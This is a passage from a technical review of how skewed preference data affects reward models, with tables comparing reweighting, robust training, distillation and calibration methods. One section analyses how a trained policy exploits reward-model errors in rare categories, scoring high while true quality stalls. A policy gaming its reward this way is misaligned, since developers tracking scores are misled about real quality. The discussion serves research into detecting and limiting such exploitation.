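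All eight models had significantly different average scores across fields. For each model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed. The field averages of NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward correlated above 0.8 with those of five of the other seven models, so the differences between fields aren't just accidents of individual training runs.

The benchmark has only one answer per prompt, so its average scores can't show whether a reward model ranks economics abstracts less accurately than physics abstracts. A model could give both fields the same average and still rank answers at random, or score economics five points lower and rank every pair correctly. Song and colleagues treat equal averages as fair because they assume expert-written abstracts are equally good in every field, but they didn't check this with human ratings.

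Their finding that the best reward models are also the fairest depends on an unsuitable measure, the difference between the highest and lowest field averages as a percentage of the overall mean. Field averages of 3 and 2 give 40%, but adding ten points to every score reduces this to 8% without changing any ranking. One model has a "difference" of −112% because its mean score is negative. Nemotron does well on this measure, at 12%, but its differences between fields were the second largest relative to the variation within fields, and adding a constant to every score doesn't affect that comparison.

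### When rare types of answer lose out

A reward difference between types of answer to the same prompt doesn't cancel when the answers are compared. If a reward model gives every bulleted list an extra point, lists have an advantage over paragraphs on each prompt, and the policy will produce more lists. If annotators prefer familiar text, that could have the same effect.

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, studied this problem in models that propose technical improvements to software. They fine-tuned a language model on successful changes from software repositories, then trained it further with GRPO. The rewards came from a verifier, a model trained on repository records to predict whether a change succeeds, which is a measured outcome rather than a human preference.

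The main public test used records of attempts to train a small language model, nanoGPT, as quickly as possible. Ideas fell into five families, including changes to the optimiser, the attention mechanism and the loss. The model proposed eight ideas for each of 28 held-out prompts. An idea counted as right if it belonged to a family that contributors had used successfully from the same starting point; the test didn't check whether the idea itself worked. GRPO made the top-ranked idea more likely to be right when the right family was the most common one, and less likely when it was a rarer one.

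The table shows results for this test and for a much larger set of changes to an industrial recommender system. Zou's team designed the correction to keep rare families in use. The rows on rarer families exclude the dominant family.

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO | GRPO with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT, share of ideas in the most common family | 41.5% | 62.1% | 33.5% |
| nanoGPT, top idea in the right family, rarer families | 42.9% | 33.3% | 47.6% |
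| Industrial, share of ideas in the most common family | 42.0% | 50.0% | 34.1% |
| Industrial, top idea in the right family, rarer families | 24.8% | 27.8% | 38.7% |

GRPO concentrated the ideas in both tests, but accuracy on rarer families fell in the nanoGPT test, by the equivalent of two prompts out of 21, and rose slightly on the industrial data.

Zou and colleagues tried rebalancing the training samples across families and report that the concentration remained largely unchanged, though they give no figures. If some families earn higher average rewards, training on equal numbers of examples from each family doesn't remove the incentive to favour those that earn more.

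A more accurate verifier made the concentration worse. The researchers added different amounts of random noise to one verifier's scores, giving it pairwise accuracies of 55%, 67% and 83%. Training raised the most common family's share from 41.5% to 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5%, respectively. This doesn't necessarily mean that accurate rewards are harmful. A verifier that is barely better than chance gives the policy little to learn from, so the share stays closer to its initial value. If one family really does produce larger gains, maximising reward should also favour it.

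The correction adjusts each idea's reward according to its family's average. If μ_c is the average reward of family c in a reference set, μ̄ is the average of these family averages and σ_μ is their standard deviation, the corrected reward is

R_i′ = R_i − λ · s · (μ_c − μ̄)/σ_μ.

Here, s is the standard deviation of rewards in the group of ideas, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The best idea from each family keeps its original reward, so the correction applies only to the others.

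Suppose two families have average rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, so σ_μ is 0.2. If λ is 1 and s is 0.15, the correction subtracts 0.15 from the rewards of ideas in the favoured family and adds 0.15 to the others, reducing the difference between the averages from 0.4 to 0.1. Except for the best ideas, which are exempt, ideas within a family keep the same differences in reward. In general, the correction multiplies the difference between families by 1 − λs/σ_μ, so it reverses their order when λs exceeds σ_μ. With λ at 1, this can happen when a group contains equal numbers of ideas from both families, because the difference between their averages alone makes s equal to 0.2.

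The correction also penalises families that work better, not just those that the verifier overrates, because a family's average reward partly reflects the real quality of its ideas.

The study shows that balanced training data and a better verifier aren't enough on their own to keep rare answer types in use. Because these families are answer types, the results don't cover what happens to rare kinds of prompt.

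### How a policy can exploit errors in rare categories

A policy can exploit a reward model most easily where the model's scores have large errors, because choosing the highest-scoring answer also favours answers whose scores are too high.

Suppose the true quality of answers and the reward model's random errors are independent and normally distributed. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both a common category and a rare one, while the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the common category and 2 in the rare one. The table shows the average gain over a typical answer from choosing the highest-scoring of 16.

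| Category | Gain in score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Rare | 3.95 | 0.79 |

The reward model's scores show the rare category improving twice as much as the common category, when it actually improves half as much. A developer who tracks only these scores would wrongly conclude that training had worked best on the rare category.

Random errors of this kind waste optimisation without making the chosen answers worse than average. Errors that consistently favour worse answers are more harmful. If the reward model scores a generic overview above the answer that solves a Bash problem, training will make the overview increasingly common. The policy can also drift towards answers unlike any in the preference data, and a rare category has few comparisons from which the reward model can learn that such answers are bad.

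The amount of exploitation also depends on the prompts used for reinforcement learning. A category that is rare in the preference data but common among those prompts is the most exposed, because the policy gets many updates from scores based on little data. If a category is rare in both, most changes in the policy's answers there will come from training on other categories. Using a larger β where the reward model is unreliable would limit the damage, but also any real improvement.

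The policy experiments above provide only indirect evidence of exploitation in rare categories. Zhu's team showed that a policy's true reward can fall when it trains against an overfitted reward model, but they pooled results across all prompts. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues compared overall benchmark scores, and Zou and colleagues grouped results by type of answer. A direct test would track the reward model's scores and independent human ratings for each category of prompt as the policy trains. If the policy exploits the reward model, scores would rise while ratings stay flat or fall. If rarity makes exploitation worse, this should start earlier in rare categories than in equally difficult common ones.

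## What happens when the training data or the loss is rebalanced

If skewed data make a reward model inaccurate in rare categories, giving those categories a larger share should improve its accuracy there, but how much should depend on the kind of error. Giving rare comparisons more weight in the loss should reduce interference, even without new data. It should not reduce scarcity error, because counting each of the roughly 89 Bash comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference ten times adds no information about what people want from Bash answers.

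A clean experiment would change one category's share while keeping the number of comparisons and label quality fixed. Few developers have run one, because most were trying to build a better model and changed several things at once.

### New preference data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million public comparisons, kept 26 million after checking and relabelling, and trained eight reward models on them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The table compares two of these models with three older ones. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers to difficult test questions, and the average includes two further benchmarks.

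| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | 8 billion | 89.0 | 64.8 | 57.8 | 71.3 | 63.5 | 67.1 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 90.4 | 66.5 | 64.6 | 69.2 | 59.7 | 67.4 |
| Skywork v0.2 | 8 billion | 93.1 | 71.8 | 66.6 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| Skywork V2 | 3 billion | 93.0 | 74.7 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
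| Skywork V2 | 1 billion | 89.9 | 64.3 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 65.0 | 72.3 |

OffsetBias and ArmoRM both start from Llama 3 and have almost the same average score, but ArmoRM scores 7 points higher on RMB and 4 points lower on JudgeBench. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 8 points higher than its larger predecessor on average and 16 points higher on RM-Bench, although the two are level on RewardBench. Preference data can therefore matter more than model size. But the older model was trained on only about 80,000 comparisons, so quantity, label quality and category mix changed together, and none of the benchmarks isolates a rare category.

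One part of the procedure could help rare categories directly, because it looks for more data where the reward model fails. It ran for eight rounds, each with four steps:

1. Test the current reward model on comparisons that people have checked.
2. For each of these, retrieve similar comparisons from an unchecked pool. Take eight if the model ranked the answers wrongly, or 8(1 − p), rounded up, if it gave the right answer a probability p above 0.5.
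3. Have several language models label the retrieved comparisons, using similar human-checked ones as examples.
4. Retrain the reward model.

Suppose Bash makes up 1% of the checked comparisons, and the reward model correctly ranks half of the Bash comparisons and 90% of the others. If the model gives every correct prediction a probability of 0.9, each correctly ranked comparison retrieves one other, and each incorrectly ranked one retrieves an average of eight. A Bash comparison then retrieves 4.5 others on average, and a non-Bash comparison retrieves 1.7. Bash's share of the new data rises from 1% to about 2.6% if the pool contains enough similar comparisons.

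Retrieval can only supply comparisons that someone has already made. If the checked set has no Bash questions, the procedure won't detect that the reward model fails on them. Liu and colleagues also changed the labelling and the amount of data, so their benchmark scores don't show how much retrieval contributed.

The researchers found less benefit in changing the loss. Among reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the original Skywork model averaged 71.2%, and every variant with a modified loss scored lower. They caution that this holds only for one family of models, and those losses weren't designed to rebalance categories.

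### Different mixtures for training a policy

Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix by selecting samples from five public data sets according to task category, prompt quality and a reward model's scores. It has about 191,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. They report that policies trained on it with DPO beat policies trained on TuluDPO on key benchmarks. The gain can't come from more data, but it could come from better data, because the researchers removed noisy and redundant pairs as well as changing the category mix.

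The filtering might even harm rare categories. In four of the five sets, the reward model that Djuhera's team used matched the recorded preference on only 70 to 80% of pairs. Removing the mismatched pairs gets rid of some bad labels, but in a category where the reward model ranks responses incorrectly, the filter would discard correct labels and keep wrong ones.

The team's tests of the original data sets include an extreme case, Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only code. The table gives scores before preference training, after training on TuluDPO, and after training on Code-Preference-Pairs. HumanEval tests programming, IFEval tests instruction following, ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

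| Starting model and data | HumanEval | IFEval | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 57.9 | 72.5 | 55.0 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TuluDPO | 67.2 | 80.4 | 57.9 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code only | 70.7 | 69.9 | 45.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before | 72.7 | 68.1 | 59.2 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TuluDPO | 80.5 | 78.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, code only | 84.5 | 71.1 | 59.6 | 61.2 |

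After code-only training, the Llama policy scored 10 points lower on science questions and 7 points lower on common sense. The Qwen policy, trained on the same data, did not drop on either. How much one category interferes with the others therefore depends heavily on the base model. Training on TuluDPO, in which code is a minority category, still produced 73% of the HumanEval gain from code-only training for Llama and 66% for Qwen.

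Giving a category a larger share of a mixed data set doesn't reliably improve performance in that category. Mathematics makes up 29% of the ORPO data set and 17% of TuluDPO. The Llama policy trained on ORPO scored higher than the one trained on TuluDPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems (82.0% against 79.5%), but lower on the harder MATH benchmark (20.4% against 22.7%). The Qwen policies followed the same pattern. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number and quality of mathematics samples may matter more than their share.

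### Adding one domain at a time

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, came closer to changing only the categories' shares of the training data. They trained generative reward models on about 25,000 comparisons from each of three domains, mathematics, code and safety. In one experiment they used reinforcement learning on mathematics comparisons, then on mathematics and code, then on all three domains. Each accuracy in the table is an average over four test sets.

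| Training data | Mathematics share | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| Mathematics | 100% | 83.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |
| Mathematics and code | 51% | 84.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| All three | 34% | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |

Adding safety comparisons raised safety accuracy by 19 points, but adding code comparisons raised code accuracy by only 2. The model had already learned much of what it needed for code from pretraining and from training on mathematics, but that mathematics training had made it slightly worse at safety. The effect of collecting comparisons for a missing category can therefore vary widely.

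The mathematics column comes closest to testing the effect of skew, because the mathematics comparisons presumably stayed the same while their share of the mixture fell. Mathematics accuracy rose by 0.8 points after code comparisons were added but fell by 3.0 points after safety comparisons were added. A smaller share therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy by itself, and the content of the added comparisons seems to matter also.

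Training settings or chance could explain the 3-point fall. Su's team also trained a mathematics specialist, apparently with the same method and data as the mathematics-only model, and it scored 86.9%, compared with 83.9% for the mathematics-only model. A third of the data is also a large share, so the experiment can't show what happens to a category with 1%.

### Reweighting the loss

If the developer gives category c a weight of a_c instead of its share s_c, the loss becomes

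L = Σ a_c L_c.

If rebalancing changes category c's share of the loss from s_c to a_c, each comparison in that category counts a_c/s_c times as much as before. Raising Bash from 1% to 10% of the loss makes every Bash comparison, including any with a wrong label, count ten times as much, and every other comparison 0.91 times as much.

When categories want the same thing, this wastes data. Suppose 95% of comparisons come from the head and 5% from the tail, and the developer gives each half the weight. If all comparisons are equally noisy, the reward model estimates a preference that both categories share as precisely as it would with an unweighted fraction

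1 / Σ (a_c²/s_c) = 1 / (0.25/0.95 + 0.25/0.05) ≈ 0.19

of the data. Ten thousand comparisons then do the work of 1,900. The cost is worth paying only if the categories disagree enough for the head to mislead the model about the tail, and a model that can fit every training comparison may hardly respond to the weights at all.

Su and colleagues tested reweighting in the second stage of their method, which combines three specialist reward models into one by distillation. The combined model, called the student, writes its own critiques of pairs of answers. The specialist for each pair's domain, called the teacher, then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the critique, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

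The comparisons were split almost equally between the three domains, but critiques of mathematics were much longer. Mathematics supplied 63.3% of the tokens, code 22.0% and safety 14.8%. The loss averages over tokens, so these shares were also the domains' weights. The correction is meant to give each domain a third, which would multiply the average weight of a mathematics token by about 0.53, a code token by 1.5 and a safety token by 2.3. In practice it is weaker, because Su's team calculates the weights within small batches, and a batch that contains only mathematics keeps its original weight.

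The table gives accuracy in code and safety with and without the correction.

| Domain and test set | Items | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, RM-Bench | 2,052 | 57.85 | 60.62 | +2.77 |
| Code, RewardBench | 984 | 93.50 | 95.02 | +1.52 |
| Code, JudgeBench | 73 | 58.90 | 68.49 | +9.59 |
| Code, Themis | 8,866 | 71.42 | 71.27 | −0.15 |
| Safety, RM-Bench | 3,969 | 90.35 | 92.01 | +1.66 |
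| Safety, RewardBench | 740 | 83.11 | 84.05 | +0.94 |
| Safety, RewardBench 2 | 450 | 64.00 | 70.22 | +6.22 |
| Safety, PKU-SafeRLHF | 2,324 | 67.04 | 68.12 | +1.08 |

Removing the correction lowered average accuracy across test sets by 3.43 points in code and 2.48 in safety. Average mathematics accuracy rose by only 0.09 points, so halving the category's weight had barely reduced it.

The average gain for code depends heavily on JudgeBench, where the two scores correspond to 50 and 43 correct answers out of 73. That seven-item difference accounts for 2.4 of the 3.43 points. The other three test sets gained 1.4 points on average, and the largest of them showed no gain. If every code item counts equally, the improvement is about half a point. The safety result is more robust, since all four test sets improved and the gain is 1.7 points if every item counts equally.

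This is good evidence that weights can matter when the training data stay fixed, though the effect is modest and the scores have no error bars. The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary reward models, because the Bradley–Terry loss counts each comparison once, however long the answers are. Each domain also had about 25,000 comparisons, so none was scarce.

### Training for the worst case

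Reweighting requires the developer to label categories and decide how much each should count. Distributionally robust training avoids both steps by minimising the loss under the worst change in the data mix that the developer wants to allow for. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applied this method to reward models.

In each batch, one algorithm finds the weights on the comparisons that make the loss highest, within a total variation distance ρ of equal weighting, and updates the reward model using those weights. This limit means that at most a share ρ of the total weight can move from some comparisons to others.

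With ten comparisons in a batch and ρ = 0.2, each starts with a weight of 0.1. The weighted loss is highest when all the weight moves from the two comparisons that the model fits best to the one that it fits worst, which ends up with 0.3. The algorithm selects that comparison only by its loss, so it may come from a rare category, but it may equally come from a common one or have a wrong label.

Mandal's team trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 public comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard errors for the overall score.

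| Allowed shift ρ | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The largest overall gain, 0.6 points, is no larger than the uncertainty in the difference. The Reasoning score rose by 4.6 points with ρ at 0.2, but the standard errors are 1.8 and 1.6, so the rise could plausibly be due to chance. The 2.5-point fall on Chat Hard is statistically clearer.

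Large shifts ruined the model. With ρ at 1.0, the algorithm puts all the weight on the single worst-fitting comparison in each batch. If a quarter of the labels favour the worse answer, the model will have been right about many of the comparisons the algorithm picks.

Most of the gain in reasoning seems to come from mathematics. In one run with ρ at 0.2, accuracy on the first of seven reasoning subsets rose from 47.7% to 61.7%, while the other six changed by between −1.2 and +4.9 points. The first subset appears to be mathematics because its percentages fit RewardBench's 447 mathematics items, while the others fit its 164-item programming subsets. Mandal and colleagues highlight a gain of 23.4 points on the first subset, but at ρ = 0.4. The same single run implies a reasoning score of about 77%, compared with a five-run average of 52%, so its gain is a poor guide to what developers should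 expect.

Robust training also improved DPO policies, whose accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training source rose from 60.9% to 64.5% as ρ rose to 1.0. Protection against shifts may not explain this gain, because preparing for a different mix of data should, if anything, lower accuracy on the original mix. The policies may instead have learned faster because robust training put more emphasis on hard comparisons.

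### Worst-case weights for whole groups

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, apply the idea to named groups, which could be categories, when training a policy with DPO. If α_g is group g's share of the training data and L_g its DPO loss, the group part of their objective is

minimise over policies: max over ω of Σ ω_g L_g, where ½ Σ |ω_g − α_g| ≤ ρ.

The weights ω_g add up to 1. Taking the maximum moves a share ρ of the weight from the groups with the lowest loss to the group with the highest. Averaging the loss over a whole group makes the method less sensitive to a single wrong label than choosing the worst comparison in a batch.

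In the earlier reward model with a single weight for bulleted lists, such group weights can equalize the loss across the two categories but can't make the model fit both. Responses with lists usually won comparisons in the head and lost them in the tail, which had 5% of the data. With ρ = 0.10, the tail's weight rises to 15% and the model's bonus for a list falls from 0.73 to 0.51 points, so it still ranks most tail comparisons wrongly. Once ρ reaches 0.35, the bonus is zero, so the model ignores lists and the loss in both categories is 0.69. Raising ρ further changes nothing, because any bonus or penalty for lists would increase the loss in one category and therefore the worst-case loss.

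Jian and Yang add two other protections. The first trains on numerical representations of the prompts that are altered slightly to raise the loss. The second assumes that each label may be wrong with probability up to ε. In the worst case, this adds ε times the margin to the loss of a correctly ranked comparison, so the margin that minimizes the loss is finite (log 9 ≈ 2.2 at ε = 0.1). This resembles label smoothing, so it addresses overconfidence from scarce labels rather than unequal category shares.

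The method is still limited by scarce data. Jian and Yang's bound on the error in the policy's parameters shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes about sixteen times as many comparisons from that group. They report that TPO matched or beat ordinary DPO and other robust versions under several kinds of shift. These results are for policies, and they don't show whether a reward model would rank rare categories more accurately.

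### Specialists for minority users

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group, then combine the models. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) did this for groups of users whose preferences differ. The imbalance in the training loss is similar to the imbalance across categories of prompt.

Zhao's team used two data sets, Personal-LLM and DSP. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support among other users. Cheng and colleagues built DSP from answers written for different domains. Zhao's team gave each simulated user one of five preference types. Three of the types were held by 5% of users each, and the other two by 25% and 60%.

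PAFO trains a personalised reward model, which receives a user's identity and past choices along with the prompt and answer. It then has three stages:

1. Train the model on everyone's comparisons. This version serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Continue training copies on minority comparisons, with one specialist for each minority group.
3. Starting from a minority specialist, train a single student on all the comparisons. For each one, the student learns from the recorded choice and from the probability that the user's own group specialist gives to it.

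The distillation gradient shrinks as the student's probabilities approach the specialist's. If the specialist gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.6, the distillation gradient is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5 times the ordinary one. It falls to zero when the student reaches 0.8. Groups that the student fits badly therefore get more weight automatically.

The table gives pairwise accuracy for minority and majority users.

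| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no user information | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalised | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Personalised and reweighted | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Most of the improvement for minorities comes from telling the model who is asking. On DSP, this raised minority accuracy by 38 points, and reweighting added only 3 more. The ordinary model had scored well below chance on minority users because it applied the majority's preferences to them.

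Reweighting lowered the majority's accuracy by 2 points on DSP but raised accuracy for both groups on Personal-LLM, so it doesn't always lower one group's accuracy to raise the other's. PAFO did slightly better than reweighting for both groups on both data sets. The minority percentages on Personal-LLM are consistent with a test set of 300 comparisons, which would mean PAFO got only five more right than reweighting.

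The minority specialists were more accurate than PAFO for their own groups, by 12 points on Personal-LLM and 8 on DSP, which shows that the minority data contained more information than the combined model used. However, they were much less accurate for everyone else, and a developer would need to know each user's group to use them directly.

### Combining domain specialists

Domain specialists are easier to use, because you can usually tell from a prompt whether it concerns code or mathematics. The table compares Su and colleagues' specialists with two ways of producing a single model. All the models are built on the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

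| Reward model | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate specialists | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| One model, mixed reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| One model, distilled without reweighting | 86.1 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| One model, distilled with reweighting | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 |

Mixed training did worse than the specialists in every domain, even though the domains had equal numbers of comparisons. This is consistent with interference. Distillation closed most of the gap in mathematics, but without reweighting it did worse than mixed training in code. The full method's advantage therefore depends on both the specialists and the domain weights.

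The result also depends on the base model. Across 16 test sets, when both started from a DeepSeek reasoning model, the distilled model averaged 76.1% and the specialists 75.1%. When both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the distilled model averaged 75.4% and the specialists 77.4%, though the distilled model still beat mixed training by 4 points. The developer has to train three specialists first, and a specialist trained on a rare category would have few comparisons to learn from.

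Averaging parameters is a simpler way to combine models. Mandal and colleagues describe earlier work in which Ramé and colleagues trained several reward models from the same starting point and averaged their parameters. The merged model did better on unfamiliar data than an average of the models' predictions, but Mandal and colleagues argue that merging fails even under mild shifts. Neither claim is specifically about rare categories. For those categories, averaging models that all learned the same head preference would keep that preference.

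### A separate correction for each category

A single correction for the whole data set can also leave some categories badly scored. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found that reward models give some language models' answers higher scores than people's votes on Chatbot Arena justify. Their correction has four steps:

1. Generate answers to 20,000 prompts with an overrated model and a reference model, and score them.
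2. Convert the gap between the two models' Arena ratings into an expected win rate. If the overrated model's rating is 50 points lower, it should win 43% of the time.
3. Find the amount to add to all the overrated model's scores that brings its average predicted win rate to that figure.
4. Label the answer with the higher corrected score as preferred, and fine-tune the reward model on these labels.

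This adjustment affects rankings, unlike a reward offset between categories, because each prompt has one answer from each model. It also made bold text less common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, where previously it had been more common.

Zhu's team used GPT-5 to sort the prompts into six types and found that the error varied between them. The mismatch between predicted and expected win rates was 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning but 0.89 for factual questions, where 0 means no mismatch. The team then calculated a separate adjustment for each type. The table gives the resulting accuracies on RM-Bench.

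| Correction | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 95.9 | 69.9 |
| Same adjustment for every category | 72.5 | 62.9 | 54.4 | 95.7 | 71.4 |
| Separate adjustments | 74.2 | 64.2 | 54.5 | 96.2 | 72.3 |

Fine-tuning on the same answers without a correction left the average at 70.0%, so the gains come from the changed labels rather than from extra training. The further 0.9 points from separate adjustments are less certain. The paper's main experiment also applied a single adjustment, apparently with the same set-up, but scored 73.9% on Chat instead of 72.5%. That 1.4-point difference is nearly as large as the 1.7 points that separate adjustments added on Chat.

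This experiment uses the categories to correct the labels, not to change how much weight each category gets. The correction needs enough votes in each category to produce reliable ratings. Arena could supply enough for code or creative writing, but is unlikely to for a topic as narrow as Polish tax law.

### Gains and costs

Gains in the table are in percentage points of accuracy unless stated otherwise. "Two data sets" means Personal-LLM, then DSP.

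| Method | Information needed | Measured gain | Cost or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and relabelled data, Liu and colleagues | Human-checked comparisons and a large pool | 8.0 on average over a larger, older model | Human checking and millions of new labels; effect of category shares unknown |
| UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues | Task labels, quality ratings and reward scores | Better policies than TuluDPO on key benchmarks, with 30% less data | The filter may remove correct labels in rare categories |
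| Domain reweighting, Su and colleagues | Domain labels | 3.4 in code, 2.5 in safety | 0.1 lost in mathematics |
| Robust reward model, Mandal and colleagues | A limit on the shift, but no categories | 0.6 overall, within the margin of error | 2.5 lost on Chat Hard; large shifts ruin the model |
| TPO, Jian and Yang | Group labels and limits on three kinds of shift | Policies equal to or better than those from DPO | More complex training; still limited by the smallest group |
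| User reweighting, Zhao and colleagues | User histories and group labels | 3.0 and 3.1 for minorities on the two data sets | Majority gained 0.8, then lost 2.0 |
| PAFO, Zhao and colleagues | User histories, with group labels in training only | 4.7 and 4.8 for minorities over the personalised model | Specialists to train first; majority gained 1.8 and 0.3 |
| Distilled specialists with reweighting, Su and colleagues | Domain labels in training only | 4.3 in mathematics, 2.1 in code and 3.5 in safety over mixed training | Three specialists to train first |
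| Category-wise calibration, Zhu, Tan and colleagues | Arena ratings and prompt categories | 0.9 over a single adjustment | Sorting and relabelling prompts; needs reliable ratings |
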